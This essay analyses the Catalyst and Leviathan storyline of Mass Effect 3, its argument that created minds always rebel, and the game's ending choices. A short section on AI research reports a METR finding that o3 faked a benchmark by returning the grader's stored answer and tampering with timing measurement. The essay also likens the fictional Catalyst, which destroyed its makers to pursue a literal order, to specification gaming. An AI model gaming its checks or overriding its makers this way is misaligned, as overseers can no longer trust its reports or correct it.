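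According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the Leviathans learned to dominate the minds of species that lived on land, then used one such species to reach space despite their size and need for water. They enthralled everyone they met. The thralls paid tribute, and the Leviathans looked after them. The Leviathan tells Shepard that every creature and nation it found became a tool, so SUPERJUMP's *Superintelligence, Black Seas of Infinity, and Mass Effect* describes the arrangement too favorably when it calls it mutually beneficial.

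The thralls built machines to help them, and the machines repeatedly wiped them out. The Leviathan objects that "tribute does not flow from a dead race." Its people therefore built an AI they call the Intelligence. According to *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*, a fan transcription of the scene, they gave it a "mandate to preserve life at any cost."

It isn't clear why the Leviathans needed their machine. A species that controls minds could presumably have ordered its thralls to stop building machines. Perhaps the control was looser than the Leviathan admits, or the thralls' machines increased the tribute. The Leviathan says only that its species could not protect the thralls from themselves.

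The Intelligence studied how civilizations develop and created an army of pawns to collect physical data from living things across the galaxy. Then, without warning or explanation, the pawns turned on the Leviathans. The Intelligence made the first Reaper, Harbinger, from the Leviathans and gave every later Reaper the same outward shape. Like the Leviathans, the Reapers can influence minds, and over many cycles they refined this ability into indoctrination.

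A few Leviathans escaped and had their thralls erase the evidence that they had ever existed. Shepard meets one of their descendants. It has watched other civilizations try to build the Crucible and fail, and it plans to stay out of this harvest too, keeping Shepard as a servant. It agrees to fight only after Shepard points out that the Reapers now know where it lives.

The Catalyst describes its original job differently. In *Catalyst/Intelligence Conversation*, a fan transcript of the Extended Cut's dialogue, it says its makers wanted it to oversee relations between organics and synthetics and "establish a connection" between them. Its efforts always ended in conflict, so it needed another approach. It admits its makers "did not approve" of the solution it found.

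Both accounts could be true if peace was the method and preserving life was the aim. The difference matters because a mediator whose talks fail can report the failure and stop, while a machine ordered to preserve life at any cost has to try something else. The Leviathan never mentions any mediation, but if the Catalyst is telling the truth, the harvest wasn't its first solution.

### Readings of the order

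"Life" in the order could mean individual creatures, species, a record of them, or the galaxy's capacity to go on producing living things. It is also unclear whether the machine may destroy some life to save more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction between respect for rights as a limit on what anyone may do and as a goal. If it is a goal, violating one person's rights is acceptable when it prevents more violations elsewhere.

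The table shows what each reading implies for the harvest.

| What the machine must preserve | If it may never destroy any of it | If it may destroy some to save more |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Forbids the harvest | Permits it if it saves more lives than it takes |
| Species | Forbids it, unless a Reaper counts as the species | Permits it if it saves more species than it ends |
| A record of each species | Permits it, but gives no reason to kill anyone | Requires it only if killing makes the record fuller |
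| The galaxy's capacity to produce life | Permits it, because younger species survive | Requires it if nothing milder would work |

Most people would read the order as protecting individuals and limiting what the machine may do to them. A lifeguard told to preserve life doesn't drown ten swimmers to save ninety. But suppose the galaxy has a hundred inhabited worlds, ten of them advanced, and machines from one of the ten will eventually kill everyone on all hundred. If that forecast is right, a machine that counts lives would harvest the ten to save the other ninety, even if the order is about individuals.

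The Catalyst's pawns were collecting data from living things before they harvested anyone. Keeping a record therefore can't explain the killing, even though storing old life in Reaper form sounds like a way to keep one.

The harvest makes the most sense if the order to preserve life meant preserving the galaxy's capacity to produce it. The Catalyst says the harvest makes way for new life, and the Leviathan describes the galaxy as an experiment with evolution as its tool. But even this reading requires the harvest only if nothing milder would work, and some milder methods seem possible. The Reapers could destroy dangerous machines and spare the people who built them, or take control of the machines, as they did with the geth over Rannoch. The Catalyst says its earlier efforts failed, but it gives few details, so Shepard can't tell whether it tried either of these methods.

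The Catalyst appears to switch between readings of its order to preserve life. It kills for the sake of the galaxy's future, then describes the killing as preservation because it keeps a record of those it kills.

The phrase "at any cost" makes this easier. People who say it usually have money or effort in mind, and they assume the listener knows what they would never give up. The Leviathans would never have sacrificed themselves, but they didn't say so. They also didn't mention the tribute, which was their reason for wanting life preserved. An order to keep their thralls alive and paying tribute would have ruled out the harvest, but it would also have committed the machine to keeping the galaxy enslaved, so the Leviathans' real wishes were a poor guide to what a powerful machine ought to do.

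### Revolt or obedience

When Shepard calls the Intelligence a mistake, the Leviathan replies, "There was no mistake. It still serves its purpose." Yet the Leviathan has just said that the Intelligence betrayed its makers, and it later says that the purpose "has not been fulfilled." These statements are compatible, because a machine can still be working on an unfinished job, and it can betray its makers by doing that job to them. The reply may also be pride, from a creature that thinks itself above the concerns of lesser species.

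Blizzard Watch's *Mass Effect* (2015) concludes that the Leviathans regarded the Intelligence as a mistake, because otherwise they would not have gone into hiding. This is weak evidence, since hiding shows only that they wanted to live, and they could have wanted that even if they thought the order to preserve life was a good one.

The Catalyst defends its actions as obedience. If Shepard has met the Leviathans, it says that it did what they expected and that they failed to see that they were part of the problem. Elsewhere it compares the Reapers to a fire, which isn't at war with what it burns. Unlike a fire, though, the Catalyst knew that others objected, and its attack without warning suggests that it expected its makers to resist.

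The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) covers people who act on someone else's behalf. It bases an agent's authority on what the agent reasonably understands the other person to want. A steward told to cut household costs by any means has no authority to evict his employer to save on heating. By this standard, the Catalyst had no authority to harvest the Leviathans. Although it defied them, it wasn't a rebel in the usual sense, because rebels give up their masters' purposes and the Catalyst has pursued the one it was given for perhaps a billion years.

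If the Catalyst rebelled, the lesson is that makers should build more loyal machines or keep them weak. But greater devotion to the order would have changed nothing if the Catalyst was already obeying it. The Leviathans needed to explain what they meant, check the machine's plan before it acted, and keep some way of stopping it. There is no sign that they did any of this, and the Leviathan says they thought of the machine as "simply another tool."

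Both answers are a problem for the Catalyst's argument. If it rebelled, it is the kind of machine it claims to protect organics from. If it obeyed, a machine can destroy its makers without rebelling, and preventing rebellions would not have saved the Leviathans. The geth disobeyed their makers but let the survivors go, while the Intelligence followed its order and hunted its makers almost to extinction.

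### Misread instructions in AI research

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies the wording of a task in a way its designers never wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known extreme example, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. SUPERJUMP compares the Reapers to this machine, and Tawsif Ahmed's *AI Alignment Problem*, a forum essay, treats the Leviathans' AI as a similar warning. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) explains that people can clean up after a weak system that pursues the wrong objective, but a strong one can plan, gather resources and resist correction. The Leviathans learned what their machine had decided only when it attacked them.

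*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organization METR, documents a much smaller case. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, o3 returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out as its own, and interfered with the timing so that the software could not measure the program's speed correctly. When questioned afterward, o3 acknowledged that the user did not intend this kind of cheating. The Catalyst also knew that its makers disapproved, but it had no score to fake and pursued what it took to be its task, while o3 skipped its task and faked a good result. METR could also inspect o3's work and throw out the result, which nobody could do with the harvest.

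### An explanation sold separately

BioWare wrote on the PlayStation Blog that expansions let it add chapters to Shepard's story "without disrupting the consistency of the full game." Many critics saw this as a weakness of *Leviathan*, which could change very little and takes place before an ending that most of its buyers had already seen. Eurogamer's review gave it 7 out of 10 and compared it to George Lucas turning up with a deleted scene five months after *Return of the Jedi*. Martin Gaston of VideoGamer, who gave it the same score, found it odd to search for a vital ally after winning the war without one. He thought the expansion would work better on a second playthrough.

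Kevin VanOrd of GameSpot was harsher, giving it 6 and calling it a "plot-hole plugger." He complained that the great revelation comes in dry dialogue, so players hear about the important events instead of taking part in them. RPG Site gave it 8 and liked the detective work that leads to the Leviathans. GameSpy, quoted in an RPG Codex round-up, ranked it among BioWare's best expansions but thought the time for exploring the Reapers' history had passed.

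The expansion cost about $10 for two or three hours of play. Even RPG Site's favourable review suggested that it should perhaps have been a mission in the main game, because it gives context to an ending that had confused people. Some of GameSpot's readers worried that the publisher had learned to charge for fixing its own plot. The Blizzard Watch essay makes the complaint most fully, comparing the expansion to finishing a book and then having to pay for its second-to-last chapter. Its writer played the whole trilogy years later with every addition installed, liked the ending, and could not understand the uproar until learning that the first players had never met the Leviathans.

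There is little evidence that BioWare held back a finished story, although Eurogamer wrote that the studio "chose to omit" these revelations from the main game. According to PC Gamer's *Mass Effect 3 Leviathan DLC to add new ending dialogue*, the expansion's extra lines for the ending were in the Extended Cut's files before the expansion came out, so BioWare had written them by June 2012. The main game had come out that March, and the files don't show whether the lines existed then.

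BioWare sold only part of the explanation. In the free Extended Cut, the Catalyst says that others created it and that they became the first Reaper against their will. The paid expansion, *Leviathan*, added the makers' account of the wording of the order, their interest in tribute, and the attack without warning. Players who skip it have to judge the Catalyst by its own account. The Blizzard Watch writer, who had heard both sides, concluded that the harvest was based on an order of things that no longer existed and that it should never have begun. The 2021 remaster includes the expansion at no extra charge, but new players can still reach the ending without playing it.

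## The Catalyst's argument that the created always rebel

At the end of the third game, Shepard meets the Catalyst on the outside of the Citadel. It looks like a small boy whom Shepard failed to save earlier, and it explains what the harvest is for.

In the version that BioWare released in March 2012, the Catalyst explains its argument very briefly, without saying why machines rebel or how it knows they always will. It calls the Reapers its solution to chaos, and describes the chaos in one line: "The created will always rebel against their creators." It says that without the harvest of advanced species, synthetics would destroy all organics. It also warns that if Shepard destroys the Reapers, later generations will build new synthetics and the chaos will come back.

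The Extended Cut added a reason that June. According to the fan transcript *Catalyst/Intelligence Conversation*, Shepard can now ask how the Reapers solve anything. The Catalyst answers that organics build synthetics to improve their own lives, but the improvements eventually reach a limit. To get past it, organics have to let the machines evolve, and evolving machines "must by definition surpass their creators". The Catalyst calls the resulting conflict inevitable. It also says that the Reapers harvest synthetics as well as organics, whereas in the first version they seemed to remove the makers of dangerous machines but not the machines themselves.

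The new reason has a gap too, because being surpassed doesn't have to lead to a fight. Children often surpass their parents without fighting them, and the geth surpassed the quarians in war and then kept to themselves for three centuries. Tali's theory in the first game, that synthetics need nothing organics have to offer, doesn't fill the gap, because it implies that the two sides will ignore each other. The Catalyst never claims that they want the same thing and can't share it, which it would have to do to explain a war.

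### Five premises

The Catalyst's remarks make a complete argument if they are set out like this:

1. Advanced organic species always create synthetics.
2. The created always rebel against their creators.
3. If nobody intervenes, the conflict ends all organic life.
4. Harvesting only the advanced species prevents this.
5. Nothing less drastic would work.

If all five are true, organic life can survive only through the harvest. Whether the harvest is right is a separate matter.

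The Catalyst's argument doesn't need the word "always" in premise 2. A single machine species that wanted to kill everything would be enough, even if a hundred others lived peacefully with their makers. Peace on Rannoch therefore refutes premise 2 as worded, but the Catalyst could weaken it to "sooner or later, somewhere" without losing much. The argument would then depend mostly on premise 3.

A 2017 essay on the gaming blog AmbiGaming Corner keeps "always" but broadens "rebel" to cover any case of the new overtaking the old. Its examples include the Greek gods who overthrew the Titans, Frankenstein's creature, and Snow White, who surpasses the queen in beauty. The writer argues that even geth who make peace have overcome their makers by ending an old way of thinking. Premise 2 is almost impossible to refute in this sense, but it doesn't help the Catalyst justify the Reapers, because being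 overtaken doesn't have to involve harm. The writer concedes in the comments that the Catalyst means actual destruction, but doesn't accept that this is the only way makers and machines can deal with each other.

### The Protheans' wars with machines

The best evidence for the Catalyst's argument comes from Javik, a Prothean soldier whom Shepard wakes after 50,000 years in stasis. He describes two wars between organics and machines. Javik appears only in *From Ashes*, an expansion that BioWare sold for about $10 on the day the third game came out, so players who skipped it missed his account.

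The first was the Metacon War. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the Protheans met a hostile machine intelligence early in their development that threatened to overwhelm them. They decided that all organic species had to stand together, and they conquered those that would not join. The united empire then held the machines off.

Apart from the Reapers, this is the trilogy's only case of machines endangering organic life on anything like a galactic scale. But the wiki's account leaves out who built the machines, what they wanted and who attacked first, so we can't tell whether the war was a rebellion. The threat was also useful to the Protheans, who believed that the strong should dominate the weak, because a common enemy gave them an excuse to do it. The organics also held out, which counts against premise 3.

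In the second case, a species called the zha, whose home world was dying, built AIs that lived in symbiosis with them and kept them alive. When the Reapers came, they took control of these AIs, the zha'til, and turned them into hostile swarms. The Protheans eventually destroyed all the zha'til by making the star of the zha's home system explode.

Some players treat the zha'til as a warning about implanted AI in general. In *Implanted AI dangers (SAM)*, a thread on EA's forum, MeinChurro compares them with SAM, the AI in the hero's head in *Andromeda*, and suspects that such a takeover could happen again even without the Reapers. Another player replies that the Reapers prompted the takeover, and that the AI was already fully developed when adults tried to merge with it, whereas SAM grew up alongside the family it lives with. The reply is right about the Reapers, because the zha'til were an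 example of machines keeping their makers alive until the Reapers arrived. They became evidence for the Catalyst's argument only because its own forces had seized them.

Javik believes that all synthetics eventually commit treachery, according to the wiki's page on him. He tells Shepard to throw the geth aboard the Normandy out of the airlock, and if the quarians and geth make peace, he says the peace can't last. When EDI tells him she has gone beyond her original programming, he answers that she chose to turn against her creators, and finds it troubling that she can choose at all.

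Javik's account deserves attention because his is the only earlier cycle with a surviving witness. But he was born long after the Citadel fell to the Reapers, so he knows the Metacon War only as history. The betrayals he lived through involved organic people under Reaper control. Traitors revealed the location of the bunker where he slept, and if Shepard encourages him to relive his memories, he describes killing his crew after the Reapers had indoctrinated them.

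In one of his stories, the Protheans bred living creatures, the rachni, as weapons, choosing ever more cunning and aggressive queens, and the rachni turned on them. If living creatures rebel in the same way as machines, the cause may be how the makers use what they make, and getting rid of synthetics would not solve the problem.

### The premises against the cases

Two other cases support the Catalyst's argument. In the older one, machines built by the Leviathans' thralls repeatedly wiped out their makers, the only completed exterminations in the record. But the thralls were slaves, so their fate is a poor guide to how free people and their machines would get along.

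The other is the rogue AI that Shepard finds on the Citadel in the first game. It steals money from a casino's gambling machines to pay for a ship so that it can leave and join the geth. When Shepard corners it, it tries to kill them both by blowing itself up. It believes that organics must destroy or control synthetics, which is close to the Catalyst's view but held from the synthetic side. It has some grounds for this belief, because the police on the Citadel hunt AIs.

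| Premise | Cases in favour | Cases against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced organics always create synthetics | The Leviathans' thralls, the zha, the quarians and humans all did | Many species appear in the games without any AI of their own | Unproven for every species, but likely for a whole galaxy |
| 2. The created always rebel | The thralls' machines; the rogue AI on the Citadel; possibly the Metacon machines | EDI; the geth's long restraint and the peace on Rannoch; the zha'til before the Reapers came | False as worded |
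| 3. Unchecked, the conflict ends all organic life | The Metacon machines threatened to overwhelm the Protheans | The Protheans held out; the geth let the last quarians go; other species outlived the thralls | No instance |
| 4. Harvesting only advanced species prevents this | Organic life still exists after perhaps a billion years | The Reapers made the zha'til hostile and recruited the heretics | Unproven |
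| 5. Nothing less drastic works | The Catalyst says its attempts at peace failed | The Protheans stopped two machine threats without any harvest | Rests on the Catalyst's word |

Premise 2 would be stronger if machines turned violent by nature. TV Tropes' *WMG / Mass Effect*, a page of fan theories, gives two possible explanations for the behavior of the program on Luna that later became EDI. AIs might be able to suffer from "rampancy", a kind of internal breakdown, or the program may have been rebelling against its situation. The second explanation fits the other cases better. According to another TV Tropes page, organics drove every violent AI in the series except the Catalyst to violence by panicking and striking first. This describes the geth and the Luna program, the two cases that players can examine most closely, but it is too broad a claim about the whole series. The heretics attacked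 human colonies that had done nothing to them, and nobody knows how the Metacon War began.

The heretic geth are a weak example of rebellion because they were following a Reaper, and the rest of the geth turned to the Reapers only after the quarians attacked. The Catalyst's own forces recruited the geth and seized the zha'til, so it can't fairly use what either group did under the Reapers as evidence of how created minds behave.

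The Metacon War shows a problem with premise 4. Advanced species build dangerous machines, but they are also the only ones who can fight them. If a machine intelligence survived a harvest, or arrived from somewhere the Reapers had not looked, it would face only species with primitive technology. The Reapers missed Ilos, and the harvest is safe only if they never miss anything.

As for premise 5, the Reapers have never tried a warning. The Catalyst explains the danger to Shepard in a few minutes, but Shepard is the first organic to reach it, so no earlier civilization had a chance to hear the argument and decide to stop building AIs. Some might have ignored a warning, as the quarians evaded the Council's law. But the Reapers would have lost nothing by giving one, since they could still have harvested anyone who ignored it.

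### Evidence that the harvest destroys

The best reason to take the Catalyst seriously is that it has watched a very large number of civilizations, while Shepard has seen one peace between makers and machines, which is a few weeks old. But the harvest makes the Catalyst's evidence unreliable, because it ends every civilization's history before anyone can learn how it would have turned out.

Statisticians call records like these censored. If a medical trial follows patients for five years, a patient who is alive at the end has survived at least that long, but the full survival time is unknown. Researchers can still learn from such patients by counting the years each one survived during the trial. The Catalyst's harvests also cut records short, but they do so by destroying the civilizations being observed.

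However many civilizations the Catalyst has watched, it could never have seen a peace that lasted longer than a cycle. Suppose ten species each live alongside their machines for 300 years before the Reapers arrive, and three of them go to war with their machines in that time. An observer who looked only at how each case ended would find three wars, seven interruptions by the Reapers and no lasting peace, and might conclude that war always comes. An observer who also counted the years would find three wars in about 3,000 years, or one every thousand years, which is a real danger but does not show that war is inevitable. The Catalyst never gives figures of this kind.

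The Catalyst also has no control group of civilizations that the Reapers left alone. The Leviathan calls the galaxy an experiment, but every species since the relays went up has developed along paths that the Reapers laid out, and the Reapers have harvested all of them. If relay technology pushes people towards building AIs, or towards treating them badly, the Catalyst would see the same result every time and mistake it for a fact about created minds.

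One of AmbiGaming Corner's readers points out a different gap in premise 3. Machines have sometimes destroyed their masters, but they have never destroyed all organic life, so the Catalyst is presenting an assumption as a fact. The reader suspects that the Leviathans built this assumption into it. The closest thing to a test is the period before the first harvest, when machines were wiping out the Leviathans' thralls and no Reaper existed to stop them, yet organic life survived. The Leviathans may have stopped the machines themselves, but that would weaken premise 5, because something short of a harvest would have worked.

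The lack of an instance is weaker evidence against the Catalyst than it looks. If machines had ever killed all organic life in the galaxy, Shepard would not be there to point out that it had never happened. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow". People can't find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing, so they may underestimate the risk of one. Premise 3 could therefore be true without any instance, but it would be a forecast, and the Catalyst states it as an observed fact.

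### A small risk over a long time

The Catalyst could make a serious case without claiming that the created always rebel. Even if most machines never rebel and most rebellions never spread, a small chance of total disaster becomes almost a certainty if it recurs for long enough.

If the chance of machines ending all organic life is *p* in each century, and the centuries are independent, the chance of getting through *n* centuries safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the disaster happens at some point is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 1% a century over 500 centuries, about the length of one cycle, that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The peace on Rannoch hardly affects the result, since a 1% risk is consistent with many peaceful centuries.

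The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, but it could fall if people and machines learn to live together or build better defences. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the later risks add so little that the total never gets much above 9.5%.

| Centuries | Total risk if it stays at 1% a century | Total risk if it falls by a tenth each century |
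|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 9.5% |

These figures are only illustrations, and the games don't establish what the real risk is or how it changes. But they show that the Catalyst would have to know that the danger doesn't shrink fast enough over time before it could call the disaster inevitable. A long peace would be the best evidence on that question, and the harvest prevents anyone from ever seeing one.

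There is a decent argument that the risk would stay high. One of Young's readers thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed once it makes self-improving AI, because some short-sighted group will eventually build a violent one and give it the means to mine resources and make more machines. On this view, the geth and the quarians growing closer every year doesn't help much, since the danger comes from whoever builds the next machine. This may be the best case anyone has made for the Catalyst, though it isn't quite the Catalyst's own, since a machine built to kill isn't rebelling when it does so. Premise 3 could come true through obedient machines, in which case the people to watch would be their makers.

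If the risk does fall with experience, the harvest makes matters worse. Each new set of species starts again at the most dangerous stage, with no memory of what the last one learned. At 9.5% a cycle, the total risk over 50 cycles would be about 99.3%, the same as the steady 1% produced in a single cycle. The Reapers leave one of their number behind to watch, so they can reduce this risk by arriving early, but the galaxy would still never reach the safer centuries.

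### Whether the harvest would be right

Digitally Downloaded's *Game theory* uses the trolley problem to argue that the harvest is justified if the Catalyst is right on all five points. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the essay's version, the Reapers have the lever, the younger species are the five people, and the advanced species are the one. The advanced species are also to blame for the danger, since they will build the machines that kill everybody. The essay concludes that the Reapers are right to pull the lever and that resisting them is selfish, though excusable in people who don't know what the harvest is for.

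The part about blame is the weakest. Almost nobody the Reapers kill has built an AI or ever will, and the Citadel's governments had outlawed AI. The essay says that the Reapers can't take this into account because they are following their programming and can't work out for themselves what a species will do. If so, they can no more be acting rightly than the trolley can. The Catalyst also seems able to reconsider, because it tells Shepard that its solution won't work any more.

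The harvest also differs from the trolley case because the Reapers' plan works only if its victims die or become part of a Reaper. The Reapers would hunt down an advanced species that escaped, whereas the person who pulled the lever would be delighted if the one person got off the track in time. The harvest is closer to a case that philosophers often discuss alongside the trolley, in which a surgeon kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. Many people who would pull the lever think that the surgeon commits murder. Like the surgeon, the Reapers use their victims as material, taking both their bodies and their knowledge.

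A strict consequentialist, who judges an act only by its results, could still defend the harvest. If machines would otherwise have ended organic life in the first cycle, every later civilization, including Shepard's, owes its existence to the harvest. The Protheans meant to absorb the younger species into their empire and, according to Javik, sometimes ate them. If the Reapers had spared the Protheans, humans might have had no civilization of their own, even if the machines had never come. Thousands of cycles of people, most of them presumably glad to be alive, are a large benefit to weigh against the deaths.

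But the essay's claim that the Reapers save far more people than they kill depends heavily on counting the younger species' descendants, who don't exist yet. The claim is unlikely to be true of people alive at the time of a harvest, because the victims fill hundreds of worlds and the younger species may be a few scattered bands of hunters. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that people have a duty to make others happy but no duty to bring happy people into existence. On his view, descendants who are never born lose nothing, and the harvest kills billions for the sake of a few. Other philosophers reject this view because it seems to make human extinction too small a loss, and anyone who wants to defend the Reapers has to reject it too.

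Every species that a harvest saves becomes the victim of a later one. The Reapers spared humans 50,000 years ago and are now feeding them into processor ships. It is as if the five people saved in the trolley problem were later sacrificed to save others. A consequentialist can still count as a benefit the thousands of years that each species has before its own harvest.

Consent is a harder problem for the Reapers' defenders. Someone who didn't know which cycle they would be born into might accept the harvest if the alternative were a single civilization and then nothing. But the Reapers don't ask. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, some Protheans repeatedly tried to surrender and got no answer. Another species of that time, the densorin, sacrificed their own children in the hope of pacifying the Reapers, who destroyed them faster. The Reapers could have offered terms, such as a ban on AI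 under their supervision, and people might have agreed even if they hated them. It is very hard to defend killing people without asking when the Reapers could have asked and some of their victims were already begging to negotiate.

One of AmbiGaming Corner's readers compares the harvest to foreign powers ending the American Civil War by killing both governments, their citizens and the enslaved people, because Americans had failed to end slavery without violence. The comparison is harsh but fits the Extended Cut's version, in which the Reapers harvest the machines along with their makers. They would kill even geth who had never harmed anyone to settle a general conflict between organics and synthetics.

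### The charge that the theme contradicts the series

In his 2016 essay defending the geth's record, Shamus Young objects not only to the logic of the Catalyst's argument but also to its conflict with the rest of the trilogy. He argues that the Reapers, which are meant to save organics from AI, are the only AIs that seem to threaten organics and the only apparent cause of the problem they claim to solve. A defender can call the geth an exception, he writes, but then the ending requires players "to ignore what you've been shown."

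He also thinks the subject is wrong for an ending. The war between the quarians and the geth was one of several subplots, and he considers it fairly minor beside the rachni or the rebellions of the warlike krogan. He compares moving it to the centre in the last few minutes to having Frodo reach Mount Doom and learn that the important question is what to do about wizards. Players had spent three games wondering how to stop the Reapers, and they had no reason to care about a new problem.

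This second complaint is overstated, because the theme was there from the start. Giant Bomb's *Synthetics vs. Organics, the Catalyst, and Endings (Spoilers)*, a player's essay, calls the opposition between synthetics and organics a constant of the series. The first game sets the geth against everybody else, and in the second, Cerberus sees machines as tools for humanity to control. Tali and the rogue AI on the Citadel both argue, long before the Catalyst does, that peace is impossible.

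This reply doesn't answer Young's first complaint. A series can spend three games on a subject and still give the wrong answer at the end, and the longer it spends, the more evidence players have against that answer. The Catalyst's speech would have fitted quite well in the first game, where the geth are nearly all enemies. The next two games give the geth a history, a spokesman and, in many playthroughs, peace.

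Several of Young's readers defend the Catalyst's logic. One, who had not played the third game, sees the sense in killing the advanced species if they would otherwise end all life. Another points out that hostile machines might also wipe out primitive life to keep their dominance, and might become too strong even for the Reapers to stop. Both ideas have some merit. If the second is right, the Reapers would have to act before the machines attacked, while victory was still possible.

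Even these readers mostly think the games support the idea poorly. The one who expects humanity's doom wanted at least one story in which an AI wipes out a civilization and only other advanced species stop it from taking over the galaxy. The Metacon War comes close to that story, but BioWare put it in a paid expansion. If every player had heard about it, the Catalyst's speech might have seemed less sudden. It would not have been much more convincing, because in that war the advanced species saved everyone else.

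Yussef Cole, writing in Unwinnable's *The Mass Effect Issue*, defends the ending on other grounds. He thinks players wanted Shepard's world to go on forever without consequences, and he compares them to technology leaders such as Elon Musk, who treat major social change as a threat. In his reading, the Catalyst tells players to make way for a new society. This is a reasonable defence of an ending in which the hero has to give something up, but it doesn't support the Catalyst's argument. Players could accept that their world must change and still want a better reason than a rule they had just seen broken on Rannoch.

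Cole also quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who observed that when Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism". People's forecasts about machines may mostly describe the forecasters. The Catalyst's prediction may likewise reflect its own history, since it is a created mind that destroyed its makers and expects every other created mind to do the same.

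BioWare might have meant players to see that the Catalyst's argument is bad. If so, it is odd that Shepard never mentions the geth, even after making peace between them and the quarians. TV Tropes raises the same question and suggests that nobody has time to argue in the middle of a battle. But the Extended Cut gives Shepard time to ask where the Reapers came from and who designed the Crucible. Shepard's closest thing to an objection is that the galaxy is already at war with the Reapers. If Shepard had mentioned Rannoch, the Catalyst would at least have had to reply that a few weeks of peace prove nothing, an answer its defenders have had to give instead.

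## Destroy, Control, Synthesis and refusal

After defending the harvest, the Catalyst admits that the harvest can't continue. Shepard is the first organic to reach the Catalyst, which takes this as proof that its solution no longer works. It offers Shepard up to three replacements, and the Extended Cut added the option to refuse them all.

### The Crucible

Destroy, Control and Synthesis all use the Crucible, which Shepard's allies have built without knowing exactly what it does. The plans were passed down from earlier cycles, and some of the missing information came from Vendetta, a Prothean program on the asari home world, Thessia. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, Vendetta's makers modelled it on Pashek Vran, who had overseen the Protheans' own Crucible project.

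The Crucible has to dock with the Citadel, which the Reapers have moved to Earth. Soldiers fight through London to reach a beam that carries people up to the station, while a fleet escorts the Crucible. On the station, the Illusive Man uses Reaper powers to control the bodies of Shepard and Admiral Anderson, Shepard's old commander. Shepard either shoots him or convinces him that he is indoctrinated, in which case he shoots himself. Shepard then opens the station's arms and the Crucible docks.

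In the fan transcript *Catalyst/Intelligence Conversation*, the Catalyst calls the Crucible "little more than a power source", which matters only because the Citadel and the relays can spread its energy across the galaxy. The Catalyst noticed plans for such a device several cycles ago and thought it had stamped the idea out. Docking the Crucible has changed the Catalyst and given it new possibilities, but it says it can't carry them out itself and never explains why.

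Shepard has only the Catalyst's word for what each option does. That is a poor basis for a decision about the whole galaxy, especially since people under Reaper influence tend to propose plans that suit the Reapers. But with Shepard unconscious and the fleet losing, the Catalyst could win more easily by doing nothing than by lying. Instead, it wakes Shepard and explains how to kill it. The epilogues confirm most of what it says, but Shepard has to choose without that evidence.

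### The military strength score

The options available depend on a score called Effective Military Strength. During the third game, Shepard collects "War Assets" (fleets, armies, scientists and supplies), each worth points. In the 2012 versions, the game multiplies the total by a readiness percentage to get this score. According to the forum guide *List of war assets in ME3 and how to get them*, the percentage started at 50%, and players could raise it only through the multiplayer mode or companion apps.

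The table combines the thresholds from the Mass Effect Wiki and RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide*.

| Result | Original, March 2012 | Extended Cut, June 2012 | Legendary Edition, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Destroy or only Control | Below 1,750 | Below 1,600 | Below 3,200 |
| Both Destroy and Control, with heavy damage | 1,750 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| One of the two does no physical damage | 2,350 | 2,350 | 4,200 |
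| Neither does physical damage | 2,650 | 2,650 | 5,200 |
| Synthesis becomes available | 2,800 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| Shepard may survive Destroy | 4,000 | 3,100 | 7,400 |

The Legendary Edition, the remastered trilogy, dropped the readiness percentage, which is why its score requirements are much higher. A player who has 6,000 points of War Assets and never plays multiplayer gets a score of 3,000 in either 2012 version, enough for Synthesis but not for Shepard to survive Destroy. In the remaster, the same player gets the full 6,000 but is 200 short of Synthesis.

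The remaster is about as strict as the original because it has more points to collect. The forum guide puts the most a solo player could gather in the original at about 7,430 points, and RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Ending choices* puts the remaster's maximum at about 8,600. By those figures, Synthesis required about 75% of the maximum in the Extended Cut and requires 72% in the remaster. The requirement for the scene in which Shepard survives rose from 83% to 86%.

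When Mass Effect 3 was released in March 2012, solo players could not see the scene suggesting that Shepard survives the Destroy ending. The scene required an effective military strength of 4,000, or 5,000 if the Illusive Man had shot Anderson. Without multiplayer, only half of a player's total military strength counted, so the maximum of 7,430 yielded 3,715. The Extended Cut lowered the threshold enough for solo players to reach it. Two guides disagree about whether Anderson's fate still affects the threshold in the remaster.

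The score makes some sense within the story. A stronger fleet protects the Crucible better, and the Catalyst describes the device as severely damaged, badly damaged or largely intact, depending on the score. A damaged Crucible gives off an unpredictable blast. At the lowest scores, this blast kills almost everyone on Earth if Shepard chooses Destroy. The story makes it harder to explain why a low score leaves only one option and why that option depends on a decision in the second game. The option is Destroy if Shepard destroyed the Collectors' base, and Control if Shepard kept it intact for the Illusive Man. This link suits the theme, but the Catalyst never explains it.

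### Destroy

To choose Destroy, Shepard shoots a power conduit. The Crucible's energy kills the Reapers, along with the geth, EDI and every other synthetic. Shepard usually dies too. With a high enough score, the last scene shows someone in Shepard's armour taking a breath in the rubble, and in the Extended Cut the crew decide not to put Shepard's name on the ship's memorial wall.

The relays break apart in the original version. In the Extended Cut, they are damaged and people later repair them, although Fextralife's *Extended Cut* notes that they still explode if the score is low and Shepard chooses Destroy or Control.

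Shepard can choose Destroy without accepting any of the Catalyst's premises. A player who thinks makers and machines can live in peace doesn't need Control to police them or Synthesis to merge them. But the best evidence for that belief is the geth on Rannoch, and Destroy kills them.

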